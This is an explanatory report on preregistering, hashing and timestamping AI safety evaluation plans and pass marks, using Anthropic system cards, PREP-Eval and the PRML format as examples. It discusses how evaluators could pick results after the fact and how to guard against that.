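# Timestamping and Freezing AI Safety Evaluation Protocols and Claims Before a Model Is Released

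## What a safety evaluation record contains and why its date matters

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards that should block such help. Outside evaluators run some of these tests. At release, the developer reports the model's test results and safeguards in a document called a system card. The card usually also contains a safety claim, which is a published statement that the model is below a danger threshold, adequately safeguarded or fit for release.

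A reader of a safety claim can rarely tell whether the developer settled the rules of the test, the pass mark and the wording of the claim before it saw the scores. Freezing and timestamping are two remedies. Freezing a document means fixing its contents so that any later change is visible. A timestamp is evidence from an independent party that the document existed by a given time. Clinical researchers have registered their trial plans in public databases for more than two decades, for much the same reason. AI testing has no settled equivalent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

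Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, distinguish descriptive statements from normative ones. The statement that a model refused 94% of a set of harmful prompts is descriptive, while the conclusion that it is therefore safe enough to release is normative and depends on a rule that somebody has to supply.

### One claim from plan to release

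Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, is a good example, partly because the company discloses several late changes. This section traces the card's claim that Opus 4.8 does not make novel biological or chemical weapons newly achievable for a well-resourced team.

The record first identifies the threat being evaluated. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold, called CB-2, for this threat. Under version 3.1, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to obtain and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Version 3.3, which applied to Opus 4.8, requires that the model "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists, and it lowers the scale of harm to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic regards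 the change as a clarification and believes that its earlier arguments hold under either text. They may, but the new wording appears to require more capability and less severe harm, and Anthropic adopted it after publishing cards for two models under the old wording.

The next part of the record is the test items. One of the two automated CB-2 tests, which Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, gives the model a small set of measurements that link RNA sequences to an undisclosed function. The model must predict the function of further sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market since 2018, and the sequences are unpublished, so a model cannot have memorised them. At this stage, the developer can still choose which tests to run. Anthropic held no expert red-teaming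 sessions (in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of the model) and no trials with human participants for Opus 4.8, because it judged the model no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model at the time. A sceptical reader would want to know how much of that judgement Anthropic made before it saw the scores.

Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out the most a model can do. Opus 4.8 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, up to one million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and eight attempts. In another condition, it could read eight earlier reports by Mythos Preview and had 24 hours and two million tokens. Anthropic notes that scores from this condition are not comparable with the human scores. An evaluator who had not said in advance which condition counted could pick either afterwards, or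 stop adding tools and tokens once they were comfortable with the score.

Two scores summarise the work: the rank correlation between predicted and measured function across all test sequences, and the measured function of the best design. Anthropic later found that two other scores separated recent models better, the correlation within the top 5% of sequences and the measured function of the median design. The two correlations rank Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview differently. Opus 4.8 scored higher on the original correlation (0.786 to 0.768) but lower on the one for the top sequences (−0.029 to 0.214). Anthropic handled the late change about as well as anyone could by reporting both sets of scores, keeping its existing pass marks on the original ones and setting none for the new ones.

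The decision rule, including any pass mark, turns a result into a conclusion. Here it compares the model's mean score over eight attempts with two marks, the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best participant's score. Using the mean rather than the best attempt can affect the conclusion, and that choice is easy to revisit once the eight scores are known. Opus 4.8 missed the lower mark on design. On prediction it exceeded both the lower mark and the 90th human percentile.

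Anthropic moved from this mixed result to its claim largely by comparing Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below CB-2. Opus 4.8 seemed no stronger on the most telling tests. However, on a separate test of evading the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders, Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic attributes the zero mainly to a grading script that wrongly penalised a reasonable approach, and adds that it does not rely on this test for threshold decisions. The explanation is plausible, but Anthropic reached it after seeing the score, and it favours the comparison on which the claim rests.

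The last step is release, when the developer chooses what to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely lets an outsider see the exact test conditions, or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Most of the choices above are visible only because Anthropic volunteered them. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three comparatively detailed reports from spring 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro) and found that none gave full details of elicitation.

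### The vocabulary of dated records

An evaluation protocol is the full set of rules for a test, covering items, prompts, model settings, scoring, exclusions and analysis. Preregistration means depositing a dated plan of a study before anyone knows the results. A result that follows a plan fixed in advance is confirmatory, and any other is exploratory. An exploratory result is a problem only if an author presents it as confirmatory. Anthropic's two added RNA scores, for example, are exploratory, and the company uses them only for qualitative insight.

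Some plans must stay secret until the test is over, because a published question set can leak into training data. An evaluator can instead publish a hash of the plan, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes if the file changes. The hash can serve as a commitment, which binds its author to a document without yet revealing it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* lists a 64-character hash of the Opus 4.8 card's content beside the time the monitoring service captured it, 23:44 UTC on 7 July 2026. Anyone who trusts the service's clock can conclude that this text existed by then. The capture came nearly six weeks after release, so it can't show whether Anthropic chose its pass marks before its tests.

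An amendment is a dated, disclosed change to a frozen plan. A deviation is a difference between the plan and what the evaluator did or reported, such as running twelve attempts where the plan allowed eight. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 shows the form a good amendment takes, although it corrects a published card and not a test plan. On 10 February the company replaced "all future models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities" with "all future frontier models exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities", explaining that the card should match an earlier commitment. The entry records the old words, the new words, the date and the reason. Adding "frontier" narrows the set of models the promise covers, and few readers would have noticed the change without the entry.

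### Four things to freeze

Freezing a protocol fixes the scoring method, and the choice of method can change a result substantially. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single correct answer. The test's designers, SecureBio, later ran both models in a harder format that asks for every correct answer, and according to Reed and colleagues, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so there is no need to suspect a motive behind OpenAI's choice of format. Small programming choices can change results just as much. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a scorer that took the last answer option a model mentioned instead of reading the line where the prompt had asked for the answer. Models that went on to explain why the other options were wrong lost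 marks, and on one test the error favoured the researchers' own trained version by 29.8 percentage points.

The record should state the decision rule separately, because a protocol can be complete and still have no pass mark. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two releases from April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed a long simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and OpenAI, which had specified criteria beforehand, classed the model as "High" risk and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Anthropic used its judgement to keep the model off general release, so outsiders had no prior rule to check that decision against. Even a written threshold may change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that reserves the right to raise its danger threshold and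 change its benchmarks with its board's approval. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard with 28 criteria, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which score ranges would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether they set those ranges before or after the run.

It is easy to overlook which version of a model was tested. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during and after training, and they often test one without safeguards because the safeguarded one refuses to answer. For its September 2026 card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran its automated CB-2 tests on the final version of Mythos 5.1, while its human experts generally worked with an earlier version trained only to be helpful. This is reasonable, but the card's summary of findings opens by stating that all the evaluations in the section used the final version.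 A frozen model identifier for each test would remove the ambiguity. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a similar measure, a scope statement that lists the checkpoint, the test environment and the active parts of the system.

An evaluator can also freeze the wording of the claim by writing down before the test what the developer will state for each range of scores. Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and added that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. These statements are consistent under the newer definition of CB-2, but would have needed more explaining under the older one, which depended on significant help. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers for falsification conditions, which are findings that would show a conclusion to be wrong,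 and for a statement of whether they preregistered them. Reed and colleagues found no concrete falsification conditions in any of the three reports.

### Why the order matters

Suppose that a model ought to fail a safety test, and that five scoring rules are all defensible. Because scores are noisy, each rule has a 10% chance of letting the model pass. An evaluator who fixes one rule in advance runs a 10% risk of a false pass. An evaluator who computes all five and reports the most favourable runs a larger one. If the rules err independently, the chance that all five correctly fail the model is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so

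P(at least one false pass) = 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%.

Real scoring rules score the same answers and tend to err together, which lowers the risk. If the five rules behaved like two independent ones, the risk would be 1 − 0.9^2 = 19%, and if they always agreed, it would be 10%. With twenty independent rules, it would be 88%.

The risk can rise even if nobody tries all five. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) restates an argument that statisticians call the garden of forking paths: a test that the analyst chose after seeing the data can mislead even if it is the only test run, because different data would have led to a different choice. This can happen even when the analyst acts in good faith.

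AI experiments involve an unusual number of such choices, and trying the alternatives costs very little. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the choice of model, prompt wording, retries, the parsing of answers and the handling of refusals among them. Vaccaro then simulated an experiment under 2,430 combinations of such choices to test whether an initial number pulls language models' estimates towards it, as it does with people. Depending on the combination, a researcher could have reported a strong human-like bias, no bias or a reversed one. The experiment concerns behaviour and not danger, so the spread of results does not carry over directly to a weapons test, but such a test involves largely the same choices.

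Evidence from other empirical research suggests that readers can't rely on authors to explain their choices afterwards. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) assessed ten published papers and found that they gave little or no discussion to many of the choices that most affected their results. One paper stated that computing its uncertainty by a different method would change nothing, but every headline result lost statistical significance under that method.

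### What a dated record cannot prove

A dated record shows what its author decided beforehand, but not whether the test was good or the result is true. This limit applies to every method of sealing or dating a document. An evaluator can freeze a weak test with a generous pass mark, follow the plan exactly and publish a confirmatory result of no value. McCaslin and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a report can satisfy their standard even if the evaluations it describes are badly flawed.

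Late changes to a protocol are sometimes justified. If the researchers with the faulty scorer had frozen their protocol, the frozen version would have contained the 29.8-point error, and they would have been right to amend it after seeing results. Researchers can still amend a frozen protocol, but they have to do so publicly.

A timestamp on a plan shows that the plan existed by a certain time, but not whether the evaluator had already tried the test in private. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers, in her preregistration template, to describe their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried and on which models. She argues that discarding fifteen prompts is not a sign of misconduct, but that it matters to readers because the researcher may have kept the remaining prompt for the result it gave. A timestamp cannot verify this history, so readers have to trust the researcher's account or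 find someone with access to the logs.

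## Written preregistration for AI evaluators: PREP-Eval and related guidance

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a broader procedure than Vaccaro's preregistration template, which is for experiments on how AI agents behave. It is intended for any evaluation of any AI system. Most of the ten authors work at universities, and two work at the European Commission's AI Office but write in a personal capacity. The authors believe *PREP-Eval* is the first step-by-step protocol for AI evaluation to include preregistration. Its structure comes from CRISP-DM, a late-1990s guide to data-mining projects, and the practice of depositing a dated plan comes from medicine, psychology and physics. The authors wrote it mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and they concede that it is unlikely to cover everything a large company does to test a frontier model.

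### The six phases

In phase 1 the evaluator writes down the evaluation's purpose and target, including the system's name and version. Carro and colleagues keep the purpose separate from the technical objectives because many evaluators start with what to measure and never state why. In their face-recognition example, the purpose is to find out whether a new system is better than, worse than or no different from the old one. The technical objectives are the measures, the race, gender and age groups to compare, and the lighting and movement conditions. The evaluator also lists the budget, the risks and any expectations about the outcome that could bias the design.

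In phase 2 the evaluator chooses methods and plans the analysis, including which scores to compute and how to express their uncertainty. The evaluator has to justify each method by more than its popularity, which Carro and colleagues found to be the main reason given for benchmarks in recent system cards. In phase 3 the evaluator turns these choices into a project plan and deposits it (step 3.2). Data collection follows in phase 4 and analysis in phase 5. In phase 6 the evaluator draws conclusions, reviews what went wrong, decides what to do next and completes the registration (step 6.4). The appendix divides the whole process into 38 task lists, 24 of which the evaluator has to work through by the time of the deposit.

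PREP-Eval requires evaluators to state criteria for success, but these mostly concern the quality of the evaluation, such as the acceptable margin of error. Carro and colleagues deliberately leave out how to get from a result to a deployment decision because the answer depends on the context. An error rate of 1%, for example, may be fine for sorting images but catastrophic for driving a car. An evaluator could therefore complete every task list without writing a decision rule, which is an important gap for a safety claim. Anyone who uses PREP-Eval to support a release would need to add such a rule, for example the score ranges that McCaslin and colleagues ask for.

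### Depositing the plan

In step 3.2, the evaluator submits the goals, design and project plan to a repository that records the date. The evaluator omits sensitive or irrelevant details, such as team members' names, and can make the submission public or share it only with a review board or a secure third party. The Open Science Framework, an online repository that many psychologists use, dates a plan when it arrives and lets the author keep it private until later.

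Hiding a plan protects the test questions but also lets an evaluator deposit several plans with different pass marks and later reveal the one that suits the result. A recipient who knew how many plans existed could catch this. Carro and colleagues leave open who should receive and manage the deposits.

They also accept a version-control system, such as GitHub, in place of a dated repository. However, Git, the software GitHub runs on, lets the person who saves a change set its date, so only the host's record of when the files arrived is independent evidence of timing.

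An evaluator might also run the test first and deposit the plan afterwards. Carro and colleagues argue that public deposit discourages this, because reviewers may ask for changes, and even a small required change is awkward for an evaluator who already has the data. The argument is strongest when collecting data is slow and expensive. An evaluator can rerun many automated AI tests in a few hours, and so could easily accommodate a reviewer's change. The argument also depends on somebody reviewing the plan, which PREP-Eval encourages but does not require.

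### A worked example: false statements from GPT-3

Carro and colleagues apply the protocol to six cases, five reconstructed from existing studies and one hypothetical, so none tests preregistration in practice. The reconstruction closest to a safety evaluation is of a 2023 study in which Stephen Casper and colleagues searched for prompts that would make GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, produce obvious falsehoods.

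In the reconstructed phase 1, the team aims to raise the share of false completions from a normal level of 30% to more than 70%, using somewhat varied prompts. Phase 2 describes the methods. The team collected 20,000 varied sentences from GPT-3 and paid annotators to label each one as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge or neither. It used these labels to train classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. It then trained a prompt generator, rewarding it when the classifiers labelled GPT-3's completion as false and when its prompts differed from one another. The researchers themselves judged the completions of 100 generated prompts and 100 control prompts. About 30% of the control completions were false, compared with 74% of those from generated prompts.

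The result exceeds the target, but as Carro and colleagues point out, nobody had publicly deposited a plan. Their reconstruction also shows how easily a plan written afterwards can include what the researchers learned later. Its 30% starting level in phase 1 is the figure the control prompts produced at the end. It also has three labels from the start, although the study reports that its experiments showed the "neither" label was necessary. If the team had deposited a plan with two labels, adding the third would have been a justified deviation to explain in step 6.4. The reconstruction also cannot show whether anyone had 70% in mind before the result came in at 74%.

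Writing a plan for deposit might also have made the team state its target more precisely. The study gave no margin of error for the 74%. If we treat it as 74 successes in 100 independent trials, the usual 95% interval is

0.74 ± 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 100) ≈ 0.74 ± 0.09,

or about 65% to 83%. The result meets the target if "more than 70%" refers to the observed share, and misses it if the whole interval has to lie above 70%. Both readings are reasonable, and the evaluator should choose between them before seeing the data. The team also had no measure of diversity. Its generator wrote mainly about Republicans, Democrats, Russia and Barack Obama, which Carro and colleagues count as a weakness, but it is hard to fail a requirement for "some diversity".

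The same study shows the danger of freezing a poor measure. In another version, the team trained its classifiers on labels from ChatGPT instead of humans, and the share of completions counted as false rose from 17% to 76%, slightly higher than in the main result. An evaluator who had promised to report only that percentage would have recorded a success, even though the completions tended to be toxic or code-like nonsense and had no apparent tendency to be untrue.

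### Changing the plan after the deposit

Carro and colleagues do not want the deposited plan to bind the evaluator, and they allow changes at three later steps.

| Step | What the evaluator has seen | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1, pilot tests | Answers on a small subset | Instructions, tools and the design of the evaluation |
| 5.1, first look at the data | All the answers | The analysis plan and the rules for excluding data or tasks |
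| 5.3, checks on the analysis | The results of the planned analysis | The estimators, meaning the scores or models that summarise the data |

In each case, the evaluator has to document the change. This seems adequate for most pilots, which exist to find unclear instructions and broken tools. But a pilot on the model under test also shows roughly how that model will score. An evaluator could avoid this by piloting on an older model, but PREP-Eval does not require it.

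Step 5.1 is harder to reconcile with preregistration. Suppose a developer will treat a model as dangerous if it answers at least half of 100 questions correctly, and it answers 54 correctly. After looking through the data, the evaluator excludes 12 questions as ambiguous. The model had answered 11 of those correctly, so its score drops to 43 out of 88, or 49%, which is below the danger threshold. PREP-Eval permits this if the evaluator explains it. The exclusion may be right, as was repairing the faulty answer scorer described earlier. But because step 5.1 comes first, the "planned" analysis in step 5.2 can already be a revised one, and a reader could mistake the 49% for a confirmatory result when it is exploratory.

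The simplest safeguard would be to report results under both the original and revised plans, much as Anthropic did with its RNA test. Carro and colleagues do not ask for this. In step 6.4, the evaluator finishes the report, attaches the prompts and scoring rubrics, explains any deviations and uploads everything to the repository. A reader can then compare the dated plan with the dated report and, if the plan was specific enough, see that it included the questions later excluded, but not when the evaluator decided to drop them.

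A change made between the pilot and the full run is much less worrying than one made after the score is known. Carro and colleagues describe the deposits at steps 3.2 and 6.4 as the desirable minimum, and mention that a team can also keep the protocol under version control and record each change as it happens. For a safety claim, such a running record should probably be the minimum. Each entry could follow the form of Anthropic's changelog for Opus 4.6.

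### What other guidance adds

Several groups recommend preregistration but say little about how to do it. Carro and colleagues cite 2025 recommendations by Patricia Paskov and colleagues, who treat preregistration as a gold standard, and the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. They also cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, which said in 2024 that it uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining their quality.

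Brundage and colleagues focus more on who sets the test. They want outside auditors to define the metrics and criteria rather than validate an approach the company has already chosen. They would protect the criteria against gaming and let the company correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. PREP-Eval has no equivalent separation, so one team can write the plan, run the test and judge its own deviations. If that team works for the developer, a timestamp may prove only that the developer chose a favourable test early.

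Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to come with its assumptions and conditions of validity, and to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A developer could freeze these conditions together with the claim. Otherwise, it has an incentive to decide after updating the model that the old finding still applies. They would let auditors adjust the scope of their work as issues emerge, so they are not asking for a rigid plan either.

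Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS require papers to include an inventory of safety claims, with three tiers of disclosure, in addition to the scope statement described earlier. The inventory would help readers match each claim to its evidence. But researchers submit papers after they have their results, so the inventory cannot show which claims they had planned to make. NIST released a draft of its guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, for public comment in January 2026.

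### Evidence of uptake

There is little sign so far that evaluators publish such plans. The *PREP-Eval v1.0* project page lists Carro and colleagues' manuscript as under review, and their repository of sample evaluations is still only planned. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that gathers published AI test results into a common format. Reuel also co-wrote PREP-Eval. In June 2026 the tool covered 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Its record for each benchmark has 28 fields, including one for a link to a preregistration. That field was filled for 0.0% of benchmarks, which means none, since a single entry would have rounded to 0.2%. PRML's creator, whose format is for hashing a pass mark, has cited the figure.

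The preregistration field in *Evaluation Cards* was empty for every benchmark, but the paper's appendices suggest that this does not mean nobody preregisters AI evaluations. The tool draws its benchmark descriptions and test results from two existing collections, and the fields it takes from them include nothing about preregistration, so it appears to have no source for a preregistration link. The field for whether somebody still maintains the benchmark or model was also empty for every benchmark. Reuel and colleagues explain that this field relies on developers volunteering the information, and the preregistration field probably does too.

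The record for MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, supports this reading. Of its 28 fields, 26 are filled. The two empty ones must be the preregistration link and the maintenance status, since both are empty throughout the collection. Reuel and colleagues also deliberately exclude commitments made before a test, because they think these belong in separate preregistration systems. They hope to link their records to PREP-Eval once it is operating.

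Another difficulty is that the field describes a benchmark, whereas evaluators would normally preregister a particular test of a particular model. MMLU-Pro alone has 5,079 results from eight organisations. If one organisation had deposited a plan for one of its tests, it isn't clear that the link would belong in the benchmark's record.

Readers who rely on these public collections will find no preregistrations, which is a problem, but the count of zero does not prove that none exist. The UK AI Security Institute's statement suggests that some do, perhaps only as internal documents.

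Fields that the collections can supply are better evidence of reporting habits. Temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, was missing for 93.9% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Reuel and colleagues also found 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outside evaluators supplied an average of 16.6% of them. Extraction may also have caused some of these gaps. Still, developers who do not publish a temperature seem unlikely to publish dated plans.

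### Cost, delay and box-ticking

Carro and colleagues expect evaluators to object that preregistration takes too much work at the start. They reply that the team would have to do most of this work later anyway, and that doing it early can prevent expensive mistakes, such as discovering after data collection that there are too few data points for the analysis. They admit that the protocol may still take more resources than its alternatives, because the team has to keep records throughout, but they expect reusable materials and experience to offset part of the difference. They give no figures for the resources it would use or save. Their reply is convincing for a study with paid annotators, like the one on GPT-3, but weaker for an automated benchmark, where correcting a mistake may only require another run.

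Delay is a more serious objection for tests before a release. Carro and colleagues say that PREP-Eval is poorly suited to evaluations on very short timelines, and most valuable where the results will serve as evidence in audits or high-stakes decisions. A pre-release test can easily have a very short timeline and also inform a high-stakes decision. Carro and colleagues suggest that a developer specify at the outset which tests it will use to check progress during development and which it will keep for the final model. This would help because the team could then write the plan for the final tests months before the launch. For routine evaluations with settled methods and decision criteria, they think the full protocol may do more harm than good. A short dated record of the method would probably be enough in those cases, as long as the evaluator notes any departure from it.

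They also reject the complaint that preregistration prevents exploration, since an evaluator can still run any further analysis and label it as unplanned. This is right in principle, but it assumes that readers and developers treat unplanned findings fairly. If a red team finds a dangerous behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, the developer should not be able to discount the finding because it was exploratory.

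The objection that written preregistration can become box-ticking has the least satisfactory answers. PREP-Eval's examples show how an evaluator could fill in the template without committing to much. Its reconstruction of a study of fairness between AI agents defines success as high accuracy in predicting the outcome of a negotiation, without a numerical threshold. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present complete documentation as proof of a good evaluation. Their tool therefore gives no grades or pass marks, but they accept that they cannot fully prevent this misreading. They also note that evaluators have not widely adopted past forms and checklists, partly because these duplicate work that goes into system cards.

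Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing in general could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose funding independent checks on audit quality and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A similar body could read deposited plans and reject vague ones, which would address the problem more directly than a longer template. It would also add cost and delay, and somebody would have to give it authority over developers.

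## Hashing and timestamping a pass mark: the PRML format

An evaluator can complete every PREP-Eval task list without stating a pass mark. A PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) file, by contrast, holds a pass mark and little else. It is a text file of about a dozen lines, and software can check whether anyone has changed it since a certain date. C. Öztürk has developed the format at his own expense since April 2026 and now maintains it through Falsify, an Estonian company. Writing as sk8ordie84, he introduced the format in *Why ML accuracy numbers are unfalsifiable*, after trying to reproduce a model's published score of 67% on a programming benchmark and getting 54%. He could not tell from the published documents what score the team had aimed for, or whether it had reported the best of several runs.

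### The nine fields and their hash

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model gives harmful answers to at most 5% of 400 dangerous prompts. Before running the test, they write a file with nine required fields.

| Field | Value in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| version | prml/0.1 | Edition of the format |
| claim_id | A generated identifier | Tells this claim apart from others |
| created_at | 1 October 2026, 09:00 UTC | When the evaluator wrote the file |
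| metric | harmful_answer_rate | What the test measures |
| comparator | <= | Whether the result must be below or above the limit |
| threshold | 0.05 | The pass mark |
| dataset | Name and hash of the prompt set | Identifies the 400 prompts |
| seed | 42 | Starting number for any random choices |
| producer | The evaluator's name | Who is making the claim |

The evaluator supplies the creation time, so it proves nothing to an outsider. The dataset hash is more useful because it lets a reader confirm later that the evaluator used the promised prompts, even if the file doesn't disclose them. But this only works if someone checks the hash. In Öztürk's sample file, the hash beside the name of a well-known image collection is the hash of an empty file. He presumably meant it as a placeholder, but the file could still have been timestamped with that hash in it.

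A hash covers the exact bytes of a file, so two files with the same content but a different order of fields have different hashes. PRML's software therefore first rewrites the file in a canonical form. On Falsify's *Playground*, a web page that recomputes the hash as the user types, this form has one text encoding, sorted field names, one kind of line ending and exactly one line break at the end. In *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*, Öztürk recalls that he rewrote the software in JavaScript, Go and Rust, and found an error in the specification with each version. Falsify now publishes 21 test files for which all four versions must produce identical bytes, but nobody outside the project has written their own version. The rules were still changing in November 2026, when Falsify began to reject dates without quotation marks, among other things. It reports that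 no published hash changed. A receipt is useless if later software computes a different hash for the same file.

The software then applies SHA-256, a standard method that turns any file into a 64-character hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. In Falsify's demonstration, lowering a limit from 0.85 to 0.80 produces a different hash, which begins 77559d46 instead of 9cb2a71b.

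### Dating the hash

An evaluator who keeps the hash on their own computer can edit the file and hash it again, so somebody else has to date the hash. PRML uses RFC 3161, a 2001 internet standard, for this. The evaluator sends the hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time, signs the hash and time together with a private key, and returns the result as a token. Anyone with the authority's public certificate can check the signature. The authority never receives the file, so it cannot leak the contents.

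The token is only as reliable as the authority. IETF's *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), a draft proposal for a different dating method, lists three dependencies: the authority's private key, its continued operation and the validity of its certificates. Someone who stole the key could sign a false date. More commonly, services close and keys expire, which could make a token from 2026 hard to check in 2036.

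The evaluator can also enter the hash in Rekor, the Sigstore project's public log for records about software. Rekor hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. The operator signs the root. If the operator later altered an old entry, the root would change, and anyone who had kept the earlier signed root could notice. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator only has to supply the hashes needed to recompute the root. Falsify's sample receipt is entry 76,716,892. In a log of that size the proof takes about 27 hashes, since 27 rounds of pairing can cover 2^27, or roughly 134 million, entries.

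An operator could still show different versions of a log to different people. Sigsum (2022), a rival project, has independent witnesses co-sign its log for this reason, and pointed out at the time that Rekor had no published threat model (a description of the attacks it should withstand). Falsify's receipts also take both the timestamp and the log entry from Sigstore, so the two are not fully independent evidence. These problems are unlikely to affect a safety test, because Sigstore has no obvious reason to help an AI developer backdate a pass mark. The evaluator's own conduct is more likely to cause problems.

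### Comparing the result with the frozen limit

In the example, the model gives 22 harmful answers out of 400, or 5.5%. The evaluator enters 0.055, and the verifier compares it with the limit of 0.05 and prints FAIL. Twenty harmful answers, exactly 5%, would have produced a PASS. Each outcome also has a numerical code, so a developer can set its release software to stop automatically after a FAIL.

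Suppose the evaluator now raises the limit in the file to 6%. The result is below the new limit, but the verifier prints TAMPERED because the file's hash no longer matches the recorded one. This message doesn't prove bad intent, since correcting a typo in the evaluator's name would also trigger it. An evaluator with a good reason for a change can instead write an amendment, a new file that contains the hash of the old one. Readers can then see both limits and, if the evaluator had both files timestamped, both dates.

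The TAMPERED warning protects a reader only if they have the original hash from somewhere the evaluator does not control. The evaluator can hash the edited file on their own computer as though it were new, and the verifier will print PASS, but they cannot get an old timestamp for the edited file.

The verifier also cannot check the 5.5%. If the evaluator looks again at the 22 harmful answers, decides that two are harmless and enters 0.050, the verifier prints PASS and the hash still matches. The metric field contains only a name, not the instructions for grading an answer. No required field records the model's temperature, although Öztürk complained about the benchmark score partly because he didn't know the temperature. A PRML file therefore freezes the decision rule but omits most of the protocol. An evaluator can freeze the rest by hashing and timestamping the full written plan in the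 same way, because both methods work on any file.

### Pass marks frozen after the run

A PRML receipt dates the file, not the evaluation run, as Falsify's documentation makes clear. An evaluator could run the 400 prompts in the morning, see 22 harmful answers, freeze a limit of 6% at noon and publish the result in the evening with a valid receipt. Öztürk's claim on Manifund, a website where projects ask for donations, that PRML "proves the bar was locked first" is therefore too strong.

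Öztürk calls the link between commitment and run the main remaining technical gap, and in August 2026 he was seeking $13,000 to close it. By November, Falsify's software included commands to start, finish and verify such a link. But the commands run on the evaluator's own machine, so they seem better suited to helping an honest evaluator keep good records than to catching a dishonest one.

One partial remedy is a run log that names the frozen file. A plugin from Falsify attaches the PRML hash to every run that an evaluator records in MLflow, a common program for tracking machine-learning experiments. A log that contains the hash must have taken its present form after the file existed. But the evaluator could have added the hash to an older log. The log is much stronger evidence if someone else keeps it. When an outside evaluator tests a model over the internet, for example, the company hosting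 the model can record the time of the first request. (Such a record still would not prove which model answered.)

An evaluator can use random numbers as evidence that can't be fabricated afterwards. Public services called randomness beacons publish unpredictable numbers at regular intervals. The evaluator could freeze a pool of 4,000 prompts, the 5% limit and a rule that a beacon's first number after noon on 1 October will select the 400 prompts for the test. Nobody can know the selection before noon. Afterwards, anyone with the pool can repeat the draw and confirm that the evaluator reported the right prompts.

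The draw also prevents the evaluator from choosing a lucky sample. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 240 of the 4,000 prompts, or 6%. A random sample of 400 will contain 20 or fewer of these just over a fifth of the time. An evaluator who had already run the whole pool could therefore try seeds until one gave a PASS, which would take four or five tries on average, and then freeze that seed. PRML does not prevent this, because its seed field takes a number that the evaluator chooses. To use a beacon, the evaluator would have to freeze the selection rule in a separate document or add the number later in an amendment.

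Even a beacon does not rule out earlier private runs. An evaluator who had already run the model on all 4,000 prompts would know its rate is 6% and could set the limit at 7%.

### Several commitments, one of them revealed

As with PREP-Eval's private deposits, an evaluator can freeze several limits, say 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%, then publish only the 6% file after the run, and the verifier will still print PASS.

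The remedy is a public register that lists every commitment under the evaluator's name. If the evaluator numbers them in sequence, a missing number reveals an unopened file, and readers can ask what it contained. Falsify runs a registry that makes files public by default, but it requires no account, so an evaluator could submit the unwanted files under other names. Falsify also plans to add a count of the claims in a set to the next edition of PRML. This should make it harder to leave some out, but the count would cover only the claims the evaluator chose to put in the set.

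A regulator or customer can solve the problem more simply by asking for the hash before the test and accepting only one. This needs no register but depends on a recipient who cares about the answer, which a system card addressed to the general public doesn't have.

### Sealing a file and opening it later

An evaluator who wants to keep test questions out of training data can publish only a hash of the protocol until the test is over. A public PRML file contains a hash of the prompts instead of the prompts themselves, but it does reveal the metric and the limit. A developer could adjust a model until it just meets a known limit, so Falsify offers a sealed option that publishes only the protocol's hash and the timestamps.

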